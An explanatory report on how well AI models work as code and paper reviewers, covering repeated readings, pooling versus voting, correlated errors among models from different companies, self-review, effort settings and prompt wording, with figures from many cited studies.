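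Repeated reading also needs some randomness to work. Dong's software ran its Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewer at temperature zero, and that reviewer's recall rose by only 1.8 points between the first reading and the eighth, compared with 19.3 points for GPT-5.6 Terra. The two models also differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole difference. Still, a team that sets the temperature to zero for consistency may pay for eight readings that together find little more than one would.

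### Why pooling collects false alarms

Each extra reading can raise more false alarms. *The More the Better?* (2026) compares one AI reviewer with several on a financial review task. It concludes that the benefit of dividing up a review is limited by what a single reviewer misses, while the number of false alarms has no such limit.

In Dong's experiment, going from one reading to eight added about 1.7 points of recall for each additional percentage point of correct programs flagged. This ratio hardly changed as the readings accumulated. It may look like a good exchange, but correct programs usually far outnumber defective ones. About a tenth of the programs that passed the visible tests were defective, so a batch of 1,000 might contain 100 defective programs and 900 correct ones. Dong's rates would then give these results:

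| | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Share of flagged programs that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 11 | 41 | 21% |
| Eight readings | 30 | 144 | 17% |
| Twenty readings, three models | 48 | 324 | 13% |

The last row uses Dong's pooled result from eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra, eight by Claude Haiku 4.5 and four by GPT-6 Astra, a stronger OpenAI model. Together they flagged 48.2% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. Because the eight Haiku readings were nearly identical, Dong estimates that the 20 readings were equivalent to about 13 distinct ones.

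The eighth reading by GPT-5.6 Terra would flag about two more defective programs in this batch and about ten more correct ones. If a person needs ten minutes to check each, they would spend two hours in total, or an hour per defective program found. The reading would probably cost far less than the person's time. The rule from human inspection still applies, but with the time spent checking flagged programs in place of reading time. The eighth reading is therefore worthwhile if a missed defect would take more than about an hour to deal with later.

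Even this may be too generous, because Dong counted any blocking report on a defective program as a detection, whether or not it described the actual defect. If the reviewer raised irrelevant objections to defective programs as often as to correct ones, then after eight readings it had flagged about 17% of the defective programs because of their defects, and the rest of the 30% by chance.

Hidden tests don't check everything, so some flags on correct programs may be justified, but there is little sign that the reviewer was finding real defects that the tests had missed. Dong repeated the eight readings on the 150 correct programs and kept the reviewer's explanations. The reviewer flagged 20 programs. Two of these gave a different result from the reference solution on an input that the reviewer had mentioned, nine gave the same result, and for the other nine the explanation contained no usable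 input.

False alarms can also vary more between runs than real finds do. In the scans by Tal and colleagues, Claude made 161 different reports that matched nothing on the list from Snyk's scanner, and 80 of them appeared in only one of the five scans. Compared with an average scan, pooling all five would more than double the number of unmatched reports but add at most 14% to the matched flaws. Part of this contrast comes from the counting method, because an unmatched report had to name the same file and line to count as a repeat, while a match only needed the same type of flaw.

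Keeping only the reports that several runs agree on selects stable reports but not necessarily true ones, because a model that misreads a piece of code is likely to misread it again. In one application, all 25 model runs reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query, although the function only printed the query and never sent it to a database. In another, all 25 runs reported the same type of flaw, which Snyk's scanner had missed, and this time Tal and colleagues thought the models were probably right.

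Zeng and colleagues instead had a model merge all the reviews of a pull request into a single report, with instructions to keep valid points and discard mistaken ones. With ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%. Precision, calculated from the published scores, stayed at about 17%.

Because precision did not change, the number of wrong comments grew in proportion to the number of right ones. Merging ten reviews found about 157 more of the 950 issues, but wrong comments rose from about 650 to 1,400. Some of the "wrong" comments may be valid points that no human reviewer raised. Most of the improvement came from the first five reviews.

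### Defects that the specification never settled

Twenty readings by three models flagged 53 of Dong's 110 defective programs. Two AI raters agreed that for 44 of the 57 missed programs, the written specification did not determine what the program should do in the case that failed.

Suppose a specification asks for "the second-largest number in a list". Given the list 5, 5, 3, a program might return 5, the second number in descending order, or 3, the second-largest distinct value. If the hidden test expects 3, a program that returns 5 counts as defective. An AI reviewer that sees the specification but not the test has no good reason to block that program, however many times it reads the code.

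The exact share of such cases is uncertain. One of the two raters was the AI agent that had run the experiments for Dong, and no person checked the ratings. An earlier classification attributed 46 of the same 57 failures to unusual inputs that the visible tests did not cover. A third model later rated the specification as unsettled for 38 of the 57 missed programs and 23 of the 53 flagged ones. That supports the idea that unsettled cases are harder to find, but when this model rated 11 programs twice, it gave the same rating both times for only seven.

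Dong also changed the specifications. For 32 of the 44 unsettled cases, a model that had not been given the hidden test's expected result added one rule about the situation in which the program failed. The reviewer then read the same programs again, four times each. It correctly described nine of the defects with the added rule, but none with the original specifications or with placebo text of the same length.

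In the other 23 cases, the new rule contradicted the hidden test, so the reviewer would have had to ignore the specification to find the supposed defect. The nine successes came from only five programming problems, which is too few to rule out chance (p = 0.06). Still, one would expect this pattern if the reviewer had missed these defects because it did not know what the program was supposed to do. For such cases, a clearer specification would be a better use of money than a ninth reading.

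### Reviewing papers with four, seven or ten AI reviewers

Research papers have no hidden tests, so researchers usually compare AI reviews with what human reviewers wrote. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) did this for 20 computer-architecture papers that already had human conference reviews. Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed each paper several times, instructed each time to act as a different kind of reviewer. Every AI reviewer worked separately and made five to ten comments.

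| AI reviewers | Share of human reviewers' concerns found | Comments per paper | Comments that no human reviewer made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 38 | 9 |
| 7 | 77% | – | – |
| 10 | 85% | 94 | 29 |

A panel of four found 72% of the concerns. If every concern had been equally easy to find, a panel of ten would have found 96%. The actual increase was smaller, but it showed no sign of levelling off. Going from four reviewers to ten found four or five more human concerns per paper, along with 20 more comments that no human reviewer had made. Wu calls these false alarms but says some may be valid criticisms. Recall was also measured leniently, because a comment on a related angle of the same concern counted as a match.

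Further AI readings add more comments, but many repeat each other, which reduces the work of going through them. Wu's software sorted the 94 comments on an average paper into 29 groups and ranked the groups by seriousness and by how many reviewers agreed. The top ten groups covered 56% of the human concerns that the AI reviewers had found, twice as many as ten groups chosen at random.

Wu's panels had both more reviewers and more kinds of reviewer, so the results can't show which of the two helped. *The More the Better?* recommends comparing any such panel with a single AI reviewer run the same number of times, which Wu did not do.

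Other research suggests that simply repeating an AI reading can eventually turn up few new issues. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) reports that 32 comments per paper from a DeepSeek model covered 42% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In a separate experiment, 512 comments from a DeepSeek model covered only 45%, and 12.8% of the 512 were distinct. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may have used different papers, but sixteen times as many comments seem to have added very little coverage.

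Two rounds in a row that produce few new comments are poor evidence that nothing is left to find. When the same researchers stopped at that point, they made 88% fewer calls to the model, but the share of issues raised by humans that they found dropped from 80% to 61%. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI reviewers looked for contradictions in papers. Pooling a second review generally improved accuracy the most, but accuracy was still rising at six reviews.

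### More readings or a deeper one?

A team can pay for a more thorough reading instead of additional ones. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they think, run tools and write before answering. Shen and colleagues tested this setting by having three Claude models each review the same 90 patches once at each of low, medium and high effort. The models could read the whole project and run their own tests. All the patches had passed the project's ordinary tests, but by the corrected labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

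| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
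| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Opus caught 12 more wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, without rejecting any more correct ones. Pooling, by contrast, raised false alarms along with recall in every experiment that measured both. Part of the reason for the gain from higher effort may be that Opus sometimes did almost no checking at low effort. It accepted 18 patches at that setting without any thinking, and six of them were wrong.

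Extra effort stopped helping much at different levels for different models. Moving Opus from low to medium effort cost 41 cents for each additional wrong patch caught, but moving it from medium to high cost $2.30. Sonnet and Haiku still improved noticeably at high effort, and for Haiku the last step cost about five cents per additional catch. Only the Opus comparison was registered in advance, so the results for the other two models are more tentative.

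The stricter tests that identified most of the wrong patches may have checked for things the original request didn't require. An AI rater judged that this was true for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, and it found a clear requirement for only six. Without those 32, the advantage of high effort over low was no longer statistically reliable for any model. For Opus, the difference stayed at 22 percentage points, so the evidence became weaker mainly because only 23 wrong patches were left. Opus at high effort still accepted eight of them.

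Across all the settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they described the defect that made the patch wrong. They may have decided that the defect fell outside the request. More effort might therefore change how a model judges a problem as well as whether it notices one. A team could find some of these defects without another AI reading by checking the comments on accepted patches.

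No one has yet directly compared one higher-effort reading with repeated low-effort readings on these patches, but prices and catch rates allow a rough estimate. Two low-effort readings by Opus cost 8.8 cents, slightly less than one at medium effort. One low-effort reading caught 33% of the wrong patches, and one medium-effort reading caught 53%. Two low-effort readings would catch 55% if their misses were independent, but they almost certainly would not be. None of the 20 Opus reviews repeated at high effort changed its verdict, and if low-effort reviews are anywhere near as stable, a second would add very little.

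Repeated readings helped more in the pull-request experiment, where separate runs found different issues. Zeng and colleagues compared models using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Five merged readings by Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.5% and cost 0.37 cents per pull request. One reading by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.4% and cost 0.59 cents. Five merged readings by Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 23.8%.

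Higher effort doesn't always help either. In the scans of small web applications, raising Claude Opus 4.6 from medium effort to high doubled the cost but left its recall at 68%. To choose between repeating a review and raising its effort, a team could run its reviewer twice on a sample of past work with known defects, then once at higher effort. If the two ordinary runs find different defects, repetition is promising. If they find the same ones and the higher-effort run finds others, higher effort is the better use of money.

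## Do different AI reviewers miss the same things?

Repeated readings by one model find fewer and fewer new defects, partly because they repeat earlier findings. Adding a model from another company helps only if the two models miss different defects. Shared mistakes do different kinds of harm depending on whether the reviewers vote on a verdict or pool their findings.

### Why a vote needs independent judges

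In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote on a yes-or-no question becomes more accurate as more judges are added, approaching 100%, if each judge is right more often than not and they make their mistakes independently. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges, 90% with nine and 98% with 25.

Without independence, this gain can disappear. If nine such judges always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right 70% of the time, no more often than any one of them. Most panels fall somewhere in between. The effective number of reviewers is the number of independent reviewers that would carry as much information as the panel:

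k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between two reviewers' errors. An r of 0 means one reviewer's errors don't help predict another's, and an r of 1 means all the reviewers made errors on exactly the same items.

The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging k independent measurements divides their variance, a measure of random error, by k. If the measurements are correlated, the variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)r times larger than that, so the average is only as precise as one taken over fewer independent measurements. For nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.391, the effective number is

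9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18

| Reviewers | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

The last row is 1/r, the ceiling that the effective number approaches as the panel grows. With a correlation of 0.391, even a thousand reviewers would provide no more information than 2.6 independent ones. Copies of a single model can be even less independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model made forecasts with such similar errors that they were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

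### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Two other tests used human labels in the same way, and in a fourth, the models chose the better of two AI answers.

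| | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs from another collection | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better AI answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of what independent judges with the same error rates would have achieved. It beat the best single judge on only one test, by 0.2 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

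The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify that judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main test, so the panel scored about 4.5 points higher than a randomly picked judge would on average. A team without labelled examples can't tell which model is best, so it may find that improvement worth paying for. Five judges would provide most of the improvement.

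Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer for 319 sentence pairs, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. Kohli calculates that only about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges had been independent. A team that released every output its whole panel approved would therefore let through far more defects than it would with independent judges.

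Some of these errors are debatable, because people disagreed about many of the pairs. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of pairs on which people disagreed most. The models may sometimes have agreed on a defensible but less popular answer. But disputed labels can't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

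### Are people more independent?

Kohli reports effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 for simulated panels of ten people, about twice the models' figures. For each item, Kohli drew ten answers at random from the pooled human labels, treating the annotators as interchangeable rather than following the same ten people through the test. The difference in panel size matters little, since the same correlations would give 3.9 to 5.5 for nine people.

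A more serious problem is that the correct answers came from the same human labels. If most people made the same mistake about a sentence pair, that mistake would be scored as correct. This scoring can therefore never count an error shared by most of the human panel, but it can count errors shared by most of the models. The effective number also rises when judges guess. Nine people tossing coins would have an effective number of nine but be useless as reviewers. Kohli's figures therefore don't show that nine people would make a better panel than nine models, or even a more independent one.

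### Voting and pooling suffer differently

A panel that lists defects can pool its findings instead of voting on them. Suppose two reviewers each have recall p, and their misses have correlation r. Together they find

1 − (1 − p)² − r × p(1 − p)

of the defects. If each finds 30%, they find 51% together when their misses are independent, 43% when r is 0.391, and 30% when they miss exactly the same defects. Correlation reduces what the second reviewer adds, but pooled recall can't fall below that of the better reviewer, because nobody can outvote a find. In a vote, weak judges can outvote a strong one. Removing any one of six of Kohli's nine judges would have made the panel more accurate on the main test.

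Correlated false alarms do less harm when reviewers' flags are pooled than when reviewers vote. If two reviewers each flag 10% of correct outputs, together they flag 19% if they err independently, but only 10% if they flag the same ones, which leaves fewer outputs to check. A vote can remove a false alarm only if most of the reviewers don't raise it.

The average correlation between pairs of reviewers is a poor guide to what a large pool will miss, because a defect escapes the pool only when every reviewer overlooks it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all answered 16 of 480 questions wrong, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model that used only their average correlation predicted 0.1%, less than one question. Some of the 16 may have had a wrong answer in the key, which would cause every good model to be marked wrong. Even so, a team should count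 how often all its reviewers miss the same known defect instead of inferring it from pairwise correlations. If the team uses the overlap between reviewers' lists to estimate how many defects remain, shared misses will distort that estimate too.

Kohli's tests did not involve code, but experiments with code reviewers have also found little benefit from combining models. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested votes, averages and several more elaborate ways to combine four reviewers. The combination it selected tied with the best single reviewer at 73.5% accuracy on pairs of code changes. The best result from any method was 74.5%, and that one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

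*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that adding a second model's comments to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the F1 score. The researchers concluded that the models largely found the same bugs, but their counts only partly support this. All five models they tested found something in 55 of the 150 code samples, and none did in 19. In the other 76, about half, some but not all of the models found something. F1 fell because the extra false alarms outweighed the extra finds under that score. A team that can check reports with little effort might still want the extra finds. The same might be true in Dong's experiment, where pooling three models' readings raised both recall and false alarms.

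### Why do models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

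Random choice is a low standard for comparison, because people and models often find one wrong option more tempting than the others. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture, the basic design of the network, raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, the statistical model implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on wrong answers about 13 points more often, while sharing a developer added only 2 points.

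The companies behind two models are an unreliable guide to how much the models' errors will differ. Kim and colleagues found that when a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Choosing only the best model from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93.

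Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 80% of the questions, however different they are. The researchers therefore calculated how often two models would agree by chance, given their accuracy, and measured how far their actual agreement exceeded that:

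(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Across 130 models, this measure rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the rise doesn't seem to come mainly from better models having only the hardest questions left to get wrong.

Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% right against 41%.

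*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that models make similar mistakes because they have overlapping training data from the internet, similar training on human preferences, and similar network designs. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Forecasts probably exaggerate the problem, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes is stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the suggestion about training on human preferences. But nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time to see how the errors change.

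Some shared mistakes may come from the task itself. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write programs to the same specification without talking to one another. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work identified gaps and ambiguities in specifications as an important source of such failures. Dong's raters gave the same explanation for many of the defects that three families of AI reviewers had missed.

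### Is a model too lenient with its own work?

If similar models approve each other's mistakes, the model that wrote an output should be the worst choice to review it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models and nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. One model answered the questions and another accepted or rejected each answer. The researchers measured the checker's benefit as

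share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

A checker's benefit is the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers it accepts. If a model is right 60% of the time, and 75% of the answers a checker accepts are right, the benefit is 15 percentage points. Checkers from a different model family than the model they checked brought the largest benefit, and models checking their own answers brought the smallest. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they checked.

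Self-checking may also add little because the model has already checked its work while answering. The stronger models in the experiment often did this. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A strong model also makes fewer mistakes, so a checker has less to correct. Both explanations could hold even if the model doesn't favour its own work.

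Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual knowledge. A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, whereas checking a fact requires much the same knowledge as supplying it. Two models that learned the same false statement will both accept it, even if they come from different companies.

When models judge code, an apparent preference for their own work may be a preference for a certain style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between two programs without knowing who had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a program with a written description of what it did over one without 84% of the time when one of the two was its own, and 76% of the time when other models had written both. After the researchers made the programs' style uniform, no model significantly preferred its own. This doesn't rule out shared blind spots, because choosing between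 two programs is a different task from finding defects in one. But it is a reason to remove comments and formatting differences before concluding that a reviewer is biased toward its own code.

### Different, or just better?

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each write programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. Reviewers saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code, and had to return a complete final program. The table shows how many of these programs passed hidden tests.

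| | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's drafts | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex's drafts | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, it fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Both changes in the pass rate were statistically significant, but the difference between the two arrangements was not.

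These results mostly reflect which model produced the final program, rather than which models work best together. About 90% of programs passed after Claude's review and about 84% after Codex's, whichever model wrote the draft. Claude could reach that level by discarding Codex's draft and writing its own solution, without finding any defects in the draft. If using a different model as reviewer helped, the cross-model pairs should have done better than the self-reviews, but they passed 200 tests out of 232 and the self-reviews passed 204.

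Codex also gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own drafts, more than two thirds of the 18.1 points it gained from Claude's review. It had spent less than half as long as Claude on the first drafts, so during self-review it may have done some of the checking that Claude did while writing. In at least one repair, the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test system from reading the program.

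Xiang and colleagues say their design can't fully separate the effect of who reviews whom from the difference in ability. Having Claude write alone was the cheapest way to reach about 90%, at 23 cents a task, compared with 44 cents for a Codex draft reviewed by Claude. The harm from Codex's reviews may also be specific to this setup, where the reviewer's program automatically replaced the draft. A reviewer that only reports defects can't break a working program unless someone acts on a false alarm.

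Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, counted the defects each reviewer found rather than evaluating the final program. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, including code, tutorials and scripts for talks, and each contained five planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, or 57%. Two Claude reviews together found 64, or 43%.

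GPT-5.4 alone also found more errors than Claude alone, so ability could explain part of the gain. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews is more useful. On the 29 pieces for which Song had complete results, the mixed pair found 82 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of four percentage points that was not statistically significant. The two models also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 of the 150 errors together instead of 85.

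The experiment is weak evidence for mixing models for several reasons. Claude's three rounds of review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline figure uses the best round. A program matched reports to planted errors partly by comparing Korean words, and many of Claude's reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also doesn't test whether Claude overlooks mistakes it makes by accident.

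Song found that using a different model doesn't help if that model is weak. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower than Claude did when reviewing its own work. The best reviewer also varied with the material. Claude had the highest F1 on code it had written, but every reviewer from another company did better than Claude on tutorials it had written. Song didn't test these differences for statistical significance.

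Dong's experiment shows how a difference in reviewers' strictness can look like favouritism. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs. After eight readings each, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, had flagged 4 of the 110 defective programs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had flagged 33. But Sonnet also flagged only 3% of the correct programs, compared with 16% for the OpenAI model. When Dong counted every problem the reviewers mentioned, not only those they rated serious enough to block a program, Sonnet flagged 59% of the defective programs and the OpenAI model 35%, with false-positive rates of 34% and 19%. Sonnet had often mentioned a problem in the defective programs but rarely rated it serious. Its readings also varied much less because it ran at temperature zero, so the experiment can't show whether being from the same company mattered.

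Together, these experiments support choosing reviewers for their ability more than for their difference from one another. A team choosing a second reviewer could test several candidates on past work with known defects, then count the defects each one finds that the current reviewer misses and the false alarms it adds. This measures ability and difference together, which is what matters when reviewers are pooled.

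### Code written by models and by people

Trębacz and colleagues tested a reviewer at OpenAI that caught a smaller share of known defects in its own model's code than in human code. When they reduced how much the reviewer could think before answering, its recall fell faster on the model's code than on human code. A team that saves money with quick reviews may therefore lose the most recall on AI-written code, which is usually why the team needs so much review.

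In daily use, the difference was small. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of its comments on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues took this as a sign that the reviewer was about equally effective on both. But the figures cover only comments the reviewer made, so they don't show how many defects it missed.

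The gap in recall could come from a shared blind spot or from defects in the model's code that are harder to find, but it could also arise because the reviewer is more suspicious of human code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites research by Crupi and colleagues in which AI judges underestimated how often human-written code was correct. A stricter reviewer finds more defects but also raises more false alarms, so recall alone can't show that it reviews human code better.

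OpenAI's test may even understate the blind spot. Its known defects were ones that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, so the test would leave out any defect that OpenAI's reviewers consistently overlook. A better experiment would give AI reviewers from two companies the same code, some written by each company's model and some by people, and identify the defects by running tests. If both reviewers did worse on all the AI-written code, its defects would probably be harder to find. If each did worse mainly on code from its own company's model, a shared blind spot would be the more likely cause.

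## Do checklists, roles and instructions help AI reviewers?

A team that has chosen its AI reviewers can still change what it asks them to do. Rewriting a prompt, the written instructions that a model receives, is much cheaper than training people to read differently. Four kinds of change are common:

- A list of criteria gives every reviewer the same questions or defect types, as in checklist-based reading.
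- A narrow duty limits each reviewer to one kind of defect, such as security flaws.
- A persona tells the reviewer to act as a certain kind of person, such as a cautious senior engineer.
- A demand for evidence makes the reviewer explain each rejection or propose a repair.

A checklist, role or instruction may make a reviewer better at telling good code from bad, or it may only make the reviewer stricter or more lenient. A change in strictness alone moves the reviewer's operating point, which is researchers' term for its combination of recall and false-positive rate.

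### One added sentence

Dong added one sentence to the reviewer's instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover. The reviewer read each of 56 defective programs once and flagged 25 instead of 10, a rise of 26.8 percentage points. It also wrongly flagged seven more of 56 correct programs, a rise of 12.5 points, but with so few programs the true increase could be anywhere from zero to about 27 points.

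A larger experiment with eight readings gave more reliable figures. The last row of the table shows Dong's earlier pool of three models, which did not have the added sentence.

| | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight readings, usual instructions | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Eight readings, added sentence | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| Twenty readings by three models, usual instructions | 48.2% | 36.0% |

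The sentence doubled the share of defective programs flagged and more than doubled the share of correct ones. In a batch of 1,000 programs with 100 defective, it would add about 31 flags on defective programs and 186 on correct ones. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, finding each additional defective program would take about 70 minutes, slightly more than the hour it would take with the eighth ordinary reading. The sentence therefore raised recall with about as many false alarms per additional defective program as rereading, but without any more readings. It also did better than the pool of three models, which flagged about as many correct programs but fewer defective ones.

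The sentence also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had flagged very few programs under the usual instructions, and with a smaller increase in false positives. Over four readings, it raised Sonnet's recall by 20.9 points and its false-positive rate by 8.0 points. Sonnet described a failure on the right kind of input for 27 of the 110 defective programs, up from 3. Some of those 27 descriptions were comments that the specification did not require the program to handle that input, so not all of them count as detections. Adding a different rule, about how to grade the problems it found, made no clear difference to Sonnet's recall.

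The sentence suited Dong's test particularly well because every defective program had passed the visible tests, and the instruction pointed the reviewer to where the defects were. It may also help in ordinary review, where the code has often passed its project's tests too. But more flags do not necessarily lead to better programs. After one round of revision, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 points higher with the sentence than without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

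### Telling the reviewer what the task is

An instruction can also reduce false alarms by correcting a misunderstanding. Dong had Claude Haiku 4.5 write code for research problems in 16 scientific fields. Each problem had several steps, and each program was supposed to carry out only one. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed 81 defective programs and 150 correct ones, eight times each.

At first, the task description opened with the whole research problem. The reviewer flagged 87.7% of the defective programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a program for one step did not solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the description to name the step under review, moved the whole problem to the end as background, and told the reviewer not to expect the earlier steps. With the new description, the reviewer flagged 72.8% of the same defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

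In a batch of 1,000 programs with 100 defective, the new description would remove about 294 false alarms and 15 flags on defective programs. Losing some of those 15 may not matter, because the reviewer could have flagged a defective program only because it didn't solve the whole problem. Recall fell by much less than the false-positive rate, so the reviewer became better at telling defective programs from correct ones, as well as more lenient.

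The exact rates are less certain than the improvement. Scientists wrote the tests that sorted the programs, but a separate expert audit found that some tests rejected correct solutions and some specifications contradicted themselves. Dong also changed several parts of the description at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. If a team's reviewer objects to nearly everything, it would be sensible to check the task description before changing the model.

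### Does asking for an explanation make reviewers too strict?

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that asking models to justify their verdicts often made them reject correct code. They asked five models whether short Python programs met written requirements. Each task had a correct version and a buggy one, and the models could not run either.

The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no on whether a program was correct, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for both an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs with the shortest prompt, 59% when it had to explain, and 73% when it also had to supply a fix. Its acceptance of buggy programs fell from 2% to zero. The effect was smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose rejection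 of correct programs rose from 26% to 34%.

The fullest prompt required the model to give its verdict before its explanation. Writing the explanation therefore cannot have changed the verdict, unless the model worked through it before answering. The request for a reason and a repair with any "no" may have been enough to suggest that something was wrong.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 rejections of programs labelled correct. In 48% of cases the model said the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14% it added a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling reviewers to ignore style would not have prevented most of these rejections.

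### What the replication changed

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* with six newer models from six companies, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The fullest prompt again made models reject more correct programs, but the increase was much smaller. The table gives the share of programs labelled correct that the models rejected.

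| Experiment | Programs and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen | Original | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 points |
| Farrag | Original | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 points |
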